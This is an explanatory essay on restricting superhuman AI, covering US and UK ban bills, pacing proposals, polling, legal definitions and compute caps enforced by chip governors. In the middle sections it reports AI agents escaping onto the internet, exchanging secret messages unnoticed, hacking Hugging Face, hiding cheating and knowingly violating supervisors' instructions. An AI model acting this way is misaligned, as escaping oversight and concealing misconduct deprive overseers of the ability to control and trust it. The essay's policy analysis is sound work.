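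Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to outperform general ones anyway. They argue that when energy is limited, a system that uses it on a few tasks should do better than one that spreads it over many. They compare a general system to an animal with traits for several environments but the ideal combination for none. The argument is strongest when the tasks have little in common. In the programming contests discussed earlier, however, a newer general model soon overtook a specialized one.

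The most impressive results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Aguirre's argument. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That equals about 100 years of work by one agent, so people can't have supervised every step. A narrow, reliable computer program verified the finished proof.

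In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down even without an outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. Terence Tao (2026) describes the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work, although OpenAI denies having seen that work. The episode partly supports Aguirre's view that experts with powerful AI can do what he hopes for from tools, but it isn't evidence that narrow AI would have been enough.

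In software, most of the benefits have come from general models. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days. To read it all in that time, the engineer would have had to read 34 lines a minute, day and night. A narrow translation program might convert the code line by line, but a rewrite on this scale also involves planning and debugging.

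These cases suggest that giving up generality altogether would mean losing large benefits. They are weaker evidence for building superhuman general-purpose AI, because the systems were not yet at top expert level in everything. Aguirre would allow a general system that is no better than most people outside a few specialties. But he would have to decide how much autonomy to allow, since neither the 10,000 agents nor the 11-day rewrite would have been possible if a person had to approve each step.

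Limits might even improve some outcomes. Aguirre cites modeling by the economist Anton Korinek and others in which automating parts of jobs raises both productivity and wages, until machines can do so much that wages collapse. On that model, tools that automated only parts of jobs could leave most workers better off than AI that could do everything. But Aguirre also expects tools to displace many workers over a period of years, and to make scams, fake people and personalized manipulation more common.

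### Why companies prefer agents

Even if tools could provide most of the benefits, companies might not choose to build them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools.

The first is economic. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how one slow step limits a whole process:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ [*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*]

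Here *h* is the share of the original time taken by a step that doesn't speed up, such as human approval, and *s* is how many times faster everything else becomes. If a person takes up half the time of each decision in high-speed stock trading, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as AI gets faster.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

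Branwen's other reason is that an agent, which can choose what to study and try things out, will learn more than a program that only receives a fixed set of examples. AlphaGo reached professional level by imitating human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

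The economic prediction has held up well. AI companies now compete to sell agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that they do so because it makes business sense and users want agents. People still set research priorities at OpenAI and would have to correct agents' work at Epoch AI, but that is because current agents are limited, so this may not last.

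The argument about learning is right about training but uses "agent" too broadly. Branwen counts a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine as an action, but a program can make choices like that without affecting anything outside the computer. AlphaGo, which learned by trial and error, is one of Aguirre's examples of a relatively safe tool. Developers could use such methods in training and still release a system that only answers questions.

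Amdahl's law also limits what agents could add in medicine. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them for trials in patients. An agent that did everything else instantly would reduce the total to six years, while tools that doubled the researchers' speed would reduce it to eight. The agent would still be better, but by much less than the difference in their abilities. If AI also found ways to shorten the trials, as Amodei hopes, the gap could be wider.

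Branwen expects regulation and fear of disasters to slow the move to agents, but writes that "the pressure will always be there". If so, Tool AI is unlikely to outcompete agents unless governments make agents illegal or more expensive than tools, for instance by giving tools lighter legal liability.

### Can the benefits wait?

Aguirre concedes that it would take longer to cure all diseases or achieve immortality without superhuman AI, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that if we wait and superhuman AI would have been safe, we can still build it later, whereas if we build it and it is uncontrollable, we may never be able to undo it.

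Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument about wilderness in 1974. Developing a valley may be irreversible, while preserving it leaves the government free to develop it later. The possibility of learning more is therefore a reason to delay, even when development looks worthwhile on current evidence.

A simple comparison shows what the argument requires. Let *V* be the value of a future in which superhuman AI goes well, and count a catastrophe as zero. The risk of catastrophe is *x* if we build now and *y* if we build later, and waiting costs *C*. Waiting is better when:

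*C* < (*x* − *y*) × *V*

If waiting would reduce the risk from 20% to 5%, it is worthwhile as long as it loses less than 15% of *V*. If the risk stays at 20%, waiting has no benefit, however terrible the catastrophe. The argument therefore works only if people use the time to make AI safer or to learn whether it is safe enough.

Who would lose out from a delay also matters. Aguirre says that "almost everyone" would still receive the benefits after a wait, but at the current death rate about 1.2 billion people, roughly 15% of those alive today, would die in 20 years. Superhuman AI would not save all of them, and better tools would save some. In his calculation, Bostrom gives the people whom only superhuman AI would save much more weight than Aguirre does.

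The option may not stay open either, as Bostrom's warnings about a pause suggest. Aguirre himself expects limits on computing to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. He doesn't rule out eventually building controllable AGI, or even letting machines run the world if people become convinced that the machines would do it better and treat us well. He wants people to decide this after a global discussion and with a much better scientific understanding of AI.

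## Who wants to restrict this work, and who opposes restrictions?

No country had a law specifically about superintelligence in October 2026, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed bans, and other campaigners want a ban that could end once the technology is safe. Several heads of AI companies would rather slow development than stop it. President Trump rejects international control of AI, and the British government thinks a ban is the wrong approach.

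### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want the strictest limits. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and introduced it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

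The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published an outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, before they introduced the bill. The table adds details from Roll Call and from Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

| Part of the bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Ban | Permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, or systems with "precursor" traits such as deceiving people or changing their own functions |
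| Pause | Stop work on advanced AI at once, until a new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
| Approval | After the pause, require companies to hold a federal charter, submit plans before development and get approval before public release |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Monitor the leading systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence |
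| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Foreign policy | Seek international agreements, and use tools such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world |

The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, about half of what GPT-4 took in 2023, so it would stop work on models far short of superintelligence. Nobody can say how long it would last, because it would end only when the department was ready. Depending on its view of AI, an administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it early with weak rules.

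The sponsors rest much of their case on recent failures of control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they cite more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar says advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and the sponsors accuse Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of doing nothing meaningful to keep their promises to stop or delay their work if it advanced faster than their safeguards.

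These incidents are good evidence that companies can't reliably contain the systems they already have. They support strict rules on containment, and perhaps a pause while companies learn to do better. Justifying a permanent ban would also require an argument such as Aguirre's claim that people could not control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, and a reason to think better methods will never arrive.

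Some people inside the industry support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

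Critics say the bill would cover much more than its title suggests. In *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen observes that one banned precursor is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors said in their own press release that current models can do. If Schlangen is right, the permanent ban would apply to systems that the pause was meant only to suspend. Anyone who possessed or funded such a system would also break the law, and the criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

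Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. By November, Casar was also talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win some Republican votes. According to Reason, he posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

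Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a similar measure. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban AI that improves itself until the government has put safeguards in place, with criminal penalties for violations (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Both proposals target the feedback loop that worries Aguirre and would not restrict a company that improved its models by other means. Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

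### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with help from parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the bill would prohibit superintelligence in the UK, restrict its precursors and start British efforts to negotiate an international agreement.

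ControlAI calls the domestic ban a first step. The ban could affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but would not bind the companies in California or China, so most of its value would have to come from persuading other countries to follow.

In a letter of September 11, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, Robin Butler. They came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. They wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a security threat.

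The UK government refused to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Lord Wood of Anfield explained in a written answer on September 28 that the general policy is for existing regulators to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The medicines regulator, for example, would deal with software that diagnoses patients.

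Regulating AI at the point of use suits a product with a known purpose. It is much less suited to a system that causes harm before anyone has put it to use, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face. No hospital or bank was using those models, so a regulator that oversaw only such uses would have had nothing to inspect.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, accepted in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, he said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the power supply and data centers to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

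John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from its owners but usually commits no crime, and can avoid the problem by buying licenses, using its own data or possibly moving abroad. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there. Copyright law also restricts a modest chatbot as much as a superintelligence.

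Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for November 13. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills, which come from individual lawmakers rather than the government, very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time. Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a member make a short speech for a new law but usually leaves the bill behind others in the queue. The bill has almost no chance of passing without the government's help. Burnham plans to make AI a central subject of the G20 presidency, but he wants a "new global code" covering its benefits and risks, which is much weaker than the ban the letter asked for.

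### Bans that could end

*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and three co-authors published in October 2024, proposes that governments first adopt laws strong enough to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The laws would require licenses for the largest training runs and prohibit AI that improves other AI or can escape from the environment it runs in. Governments would then build international institutions to keep the rules stable, and only after that try to develop very powerful AI under human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Nate Soares is president, has drafted a treaty with even stricter limits.

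The proposal gives governments 20 years on the grounds that institutions take that long to build, and that the science of controlling AI might take as long again. But a date is a poor measure of whether either is ready, because researchers could learn to control AI in eight years or make no progress in 30.

The Statement on Superintelligence, launched by Aguirre's Future of Life Institute on October 22, 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, by which it means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition has no set end date and would last until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

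The signatories are unusually varied. A press page dated the following March, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Steve Bannon, Susan Rice (Barack Obama's national security adviser), the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and five Nobel laureates. Evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and Meghan also signed.

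The signatories agree on a prohibition now but not on what should follow. Bengio talks about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", and thinks it could help with major global problems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need for superintelligence at all, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls it "completely unnecessary". The coalition would probably split if scientists ever reached a consensus that superintelligence was safe.

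It is also unclear how anyone would meet the scientific condition. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have a superintelligent system to study, which the prohibition would prevent. Supporters can answer that engineers work out the theory of meltdowns before they build a reactor. Much depends on how well results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. The statement also calls for public support without specifying which public. A majority in the United States could not consent for people in India or Brazil, who would face the same risks.

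### Slowing down without a ban

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. They feared that automated AI research would make progress too fast for people to understand or control. Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort.

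The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for preparation, not an immediate change of speed. This made it easier for people with very different hopes to sign it. One OpenAI employee wrote of a future with many artificial superintelligences and promised to fight a permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban".

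OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. On the first day, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that used LinkedIn's staff numbers. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, so support was much stronger among senior leaders than those percentages suggest. Few or no prominent people signed from Musk's company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

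The signatories had practical reasons to involve the government. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to limit their business. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted companies to disclose more about how they train their strongest models and use them internally. He added that disclosure alone would not stop an international race, because countries also need ways to verify that others keep their promises.

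Soares thought the letter much too soft. He said experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers had that disagreement about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also thinks the better "security measures" hoped for in the letter would be useless once AI was seriously improving itself. Mowshowitz shares much of his worry but defends the cautious wording, since fewer people would have signed a blunter letter.

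That autumn, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He still wants to build it, because he thinks holding back would deprive people of its benefits or leave authoritarian governments to build it.

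*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing and audits, and evaluators would work inside the labs with nearly the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In his view, the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, so how to build it matters as well as whether to.

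The waiting period would matter most if AI research sped up. Take the earlier model of the feedback loop, in which each generation takes *r* times as long as the last. With a wait of *w* years between generations, the time for *n* generations becomes:

years = (1 − *r*^*n*) ÷ (1 − *r*) + (*n* − 1) · *w*

If *r* is 0.7, ten generations take 3.2 years without a wait and about 5.5 years with a 90-day wait. Twenty generations take 3.3 years without the wait and about 8 years with it. The wait therefore prevents generations from arriving faster and faster without limit, while adding little to the length of a slow project.

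This assumes that every generation triggers the rule. A company might make many small improvements, so that no model is "much stronger" than the last, or use its older models to prepare the next training run during the waiting period. The rule would also do nothing about a model that was already too dangerous to use. Evaluators inside the labs could help with the small improvements if the law let them judge a series of small steps as one large one.

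In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's whole proposal depends on that assumption. If careful work can make superhuman AI safe, a few months between generations of models may be enough, but if Aguirre is right that current methods can't produce a controllable superintelligence, the same rules would mainly delay the loss of control by a few years.

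### Who should write the rules?

The day before the American bill appeared, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports. An international regulator would limit every country, including the United States, which he thinks is ahead.

Trump's position also affects what Congress can do alone. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one too. Their objection remains unanswered if the American president refuses to negotiate. Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week, on limits that would include a ban on superintelligence. Khanna asked for a narrower agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

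David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, attacked Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 Axios story *AI leaders beg*. The phrase means rules that end up serving the companies they should restrain. If testing and audits cost, say, $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily afford them, but a start-up with $30 million could not survive. A ban on larger training runs could also protect the leading companies, which could keep selling their existing models while rivals were barred from training larger ones to overtake them.

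Regulatory capture is a danger with any licensing system. But Amodei's rules are for frontier companies, so lawmakers could spare start-ups by applying them only to the largest developers. The waiting period would also hurt the leader more than its rivals, who could use the time to catch up. The American bill is even harder to explain as an attempt to help incumbents, since on Schlangen's reading it would make their best products illegal.

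Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion of Amodei's motives but wants regulation. He agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is ahead, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. That conflict of interest is a good reason for outsiders to write and enforce the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad.

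China's published position supports human control of AI and opposes American restrictions. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which its foreign ministry issued in October 2023, says developers should ensure AI always remains under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. None of these proposals would ban superintelligence.

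There may be enough agreement for a treaty on keeping people in control of AI, but export controls would be an obstacle. Sanders and Casar would use them to stop the development of superintelligence abroad, and Amodei has proposed denying chips to adversaries. China regards such measures as an attempt to hold it back. An American negotiator might have to offer access to chips in return for inspections.

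### What do the public want?

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside its statement. The poll found that 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized the result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted all the other respondents as opposed, which would include people who were unsure and people who wanted only light regulation.

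The 64% figure is closer to the demand in the statement. That majority combines people who thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was safe and controllable, including any who would welcome it in five years, with those who thought it should never be developed.

Other polls asked about milder measures, or about AI in general.

| Poll of US adults | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
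| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is safe and controllable, or never |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | How to regulate advanced AI | 73% wanted robust regulation |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | Whether to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or go faster with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed |
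| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 50% were more concerned than excited, 10% more excited than concerned |

The wording of the poll questions matters a great deal. Support is highest in Gallup's question, which offers familiar protections such as data security and mentions slower progress as the only drawback. The phrase "until it is safe" also makes agreement easy, because few people would choose to build something before it was safe. A question that mentioned a delay to medical treatments, or a Chinese company that would keep building anyway, would be a harder test of support for a ban. Pew's result is compatible with almost any policy, since someone can be worried about deepfakes or their job without having a view on superintelligence.

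All of these polls also came before the AI escapes and hacking incidents of summer 2026, so they may understate current concern. But in all of them, very few Americans wanted companies to go as fast as possible without rules.

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, starting in January. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few races but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

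## Can a law tell superhuman general-purpose AI from permitted AI?

Developers need to know whether a ban covers a system before they start training it. A law could draw the line in four main ways: define the forbidden system in words, test for generality and then for capability, cap computation, or use liability to make the riskiest systems expensive to build. None of these reliably identifies superhuman general-purpose AI, because rules that refer to human ability are vague and the precise rules measure something else, such as computation.

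Three systems make useful test cases. Claude Fable 5.2 represents the current frontier. AlphaFold 2 is clearly narrow and took very little computation to train. Evo 2 is a harder case because its training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and it can write DNA, which might help someone design a pathogen.

| Rule | Claude Fable 5.2 | AlphaFold 2 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill: superintelligence | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
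| US bill: "precursor" traits | Probably banned | Probably not covered | Possibly banned |
| ControlAI's UK draft | Legal to use, hard to improve | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act | General, with high-impact capabilities | Neither | Neither |
| Aguirre's compute caps | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Too large | Allowed | Too large without an exemption |
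| Aguirre's strict liability | Covered, unless it counts as small | Exempt | Exempt |

### The American definition

The outline that Sanders and Casar published on September 3, 2026, defined artificial superintelligence as a system able either to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also included any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

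The definition seems to have narrowed in the three weeks before they introduced the bill. Stan describes the introduced text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call also describes AI that exceeds human cognition, and does not mention AI that only matches it.

Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for people who work on AI laws, warns that changing a few words can substantially alter a law's reach. Chen and colleagues think the leading models already match people across many domains, so a prosecutor could have cited them to argue that the outline, which used the word "match", banned Fable 5.2. Under the later wording, the prosecutor would have to show that the model beats people at most tasks.

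Whether an AI is superhuman depends on which people it is compared with. Fable 5.2 probably does better than an average adult at most work done on a computer, since the average adult can't write software or read Finnish. Specialists are much harder to outperform, as the low scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest. "Most tasks" is equally unclear, because lawyers can argue about what counts as one task. Translation among 100 languages could be a single task, or 9,900 if each pair of languages counts separately in each direction.

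Lord Tarassenko suggested a clearer standard in a House of Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). He said the best definition of superintelligence was in Google DeepMind's paper on levels of AGI, whose top level requires AI to outperform every human. That makes clear whom to compare the AI with, but a ban starting at that level would come very late, because it would still allow a system that beat 99% of experts at everything.

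The other half of the American definition, the ability to disempower humanity, is closer to what worries the sponsors. Nobody can safely run a complete test for it, because a system could pass only by disempowering humanity. Evaluators would have to infer the ability from tests of separate skills such as hacking and persuasion.

The bill's list of "precursor" traits makes most of this argument unnecessary for current models. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, any one of which makes a system illegal. The six include hacking, deceiving people and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Another is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Schlangen points out that "greatly" applies only to "accelerate", so any automation might be enough.

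The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face probably displayed two. Axios reports that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Fable 5.2 would probably qualify because it is used in AI research.

The list might also cover Evo 2, a DNA model, if a court decided that it helped people design biological weapons. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data to reduce that risk, but other researchers can train the model further. Evo 2 may well need safeguards, but it is an odd target for a ban on superintelligence. Because its weights are public and the bill also forbids possession, a biologist with a copy on a university computer could be breaking the law.

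Because the American bill is so broad, it is hard to evade, but it also covers systems it shouldn't. In practice, its effect would depend heavily on whom prosecutors chose to charge.

### The British definition

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The definition does not compare AI with people.

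This definition covers any system that is powerful enough, whether or not it is general. A program that could only hack would qualify if it hacked well enough to disable the police. That may be sensible in a national security law, but it would not separate general systems from narrow ones.

Sobel has also backed an amendment with a different definition. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covers AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". A system that could defeat the British authorities and had no effect abroad would be superintelligent under the bill but not under the amendment. In January 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the Lords that people were still debating the definition and whether superintelligence was achievable (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

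Since no one would test a system by letting it try to subvert the army, ControlAI's draft relies on four precursor skills:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- acquiring enough money to buy equipment, services or staff
- developing dangerous technology, such as weapons.

A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", meaning that people do little more than approve its actions, supply resources or follow its instructions. This condition probably keeps Evo 2 permitted, because scientists choose what it works on and what to do with the results.

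The draft makes it illegal to work on improving a precursor skill, either deliberately or with reckless disregard for the risk of superintelligence. Unlike the American bill, it does not make it illegal to possess a system with such a skill. An improvement counts if an expert would consider it a "meaningful increase". Developers would also have to filter their training data and manage any other abilities that might carry over into the four skills.

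That last duty could be very demanding. Language models tend to gain skills together, so a model that gets better at finding ordinary software bugs will probably get better at finding the ones hackers use. The draft would therefore let people in Britain keep using Fable 5.2 but make it risky to train a better model there. Deliberately working towards AI that carries out AI research without human approval at each stage would be punishable by up to life in prison.

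The draft still has some mistakes. The penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to section 13(7), which covers a minister's duty to review an assessment, but the offense is in section 13(9). That is easy to fix. A bigger problem is that the offenses don't apply to work carried out wholly abroad. A company could avoid them by moving the whole project, though moving only the computers might not be enough, since organizational work in Britain can also count.

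Two provisions deal well with problems that the other proposals mostly leave open. The first would let inspectors test a model without the company watching or recording the test, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. The second would require the government to protect developers who took the prescribed precautions and then reported that they had accidentally built a prohibited model. Developers can't fully predict what a training run will produce, so without that protection an honest company could commit a crime if its model turned out more capable than expected.

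### The EU's two steps

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, regulators first decide whether a model is general-purpose, then whether it is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act is the only one of the four approaches already in force.

| | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | "Significant generality", and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models |
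| Compute indicator | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Main duties | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data | Also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |

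Both numbers are indicators and can be overridden. The lower one comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which give the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. That model exceeds the number but isn't general-purpose because it does only one kind of task. A company can also argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a smaller model does. The Commission can change the higher number without a new Act.

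The two tests classify all three examples correctly. Fable 5.2 meets both, while AlphaFold 2 meets neither and was trained with far less compute than either compute threshold. Evo 2 was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but the indicator for generality doesn't apply to it because it generates DNA.

The Act identifies the most capable models without comparing them with humans. A model has high-impact capabilities if it is about as good as the best existing models, however capable those are. The test therefore always covers the leading models, but it can't be used to tell when they become superhuman. A ban based on it would forbid anyone to match the current leader. If lawmakers had adopted such a ban in 2019, it would have stopped progress at GPT-2.

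The Act would let a company sell a superhuman general-purpose model in Europe if it met the duties in the table. Aguirre complains that the Act doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, exempts military AI, and restricts only deployment in the EU, which leaves companies free to develop such systems. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market. A company could therefore avoid most of the duties by keeping its best model in the laboratory to design the next one, which is the feedback loop Aguirre fears.

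### Aguirre's compute caps

Aguirre thinks the definition of a prohibited system should be "as crisp as possible", so he would ban superintelligence by limiting the number of operations. He proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any model output, including training and reasoning. A second cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would limit how fast a system runs. Companies would have to report on models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

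In early 2025, 10^18 FLOP/s was roughly the output of 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100 of its newer B200s, which cost about $5 million. The higher cap would allow 100 times that speed.

A numerical limit on compute still needs rules for what to count. Under Aguirre's rules, the compute used to train a large model also counts toward a smaller model trained to imitate it. If the large model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the smaller one took 10^24, the smaller model's total is 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP. This closes one loophole, but discarded trial versions don't count, so a company could train 50 models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP each, keep the best and report only one-fiftieth of the total. The rules are also hard to apply to text from the internet, much of which now comes from other AI models. Taken literally, they would add to a model's total the training compute of every model whose unedited writing was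 in its training data.

Enforcement would depend on the chips themselves. Aguirre compares this to a stolen phone that its owner can lock remotely. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, and a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could use it in several ways:

- **Location.** The governor sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can't be more than 150 km away.
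- **Connections.** A chip connects only to other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- **Metering.** The governor licenses a certain amount of computation, and the chip stops when the license runs out.
- **Speed.** The hardware limits how fast a model can run.
- **Proof of training.** The chips produce a signed record of the code, data and computation used to train a model.

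Aguirre believes chips already have the hardware for a first version of this. He would begin with an American pause on larger training runs, then require companies to register large runs and get regular permission to operate large clusters. An international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would come next, and countries that joined would restrict exports of the best chips to those that didn't.

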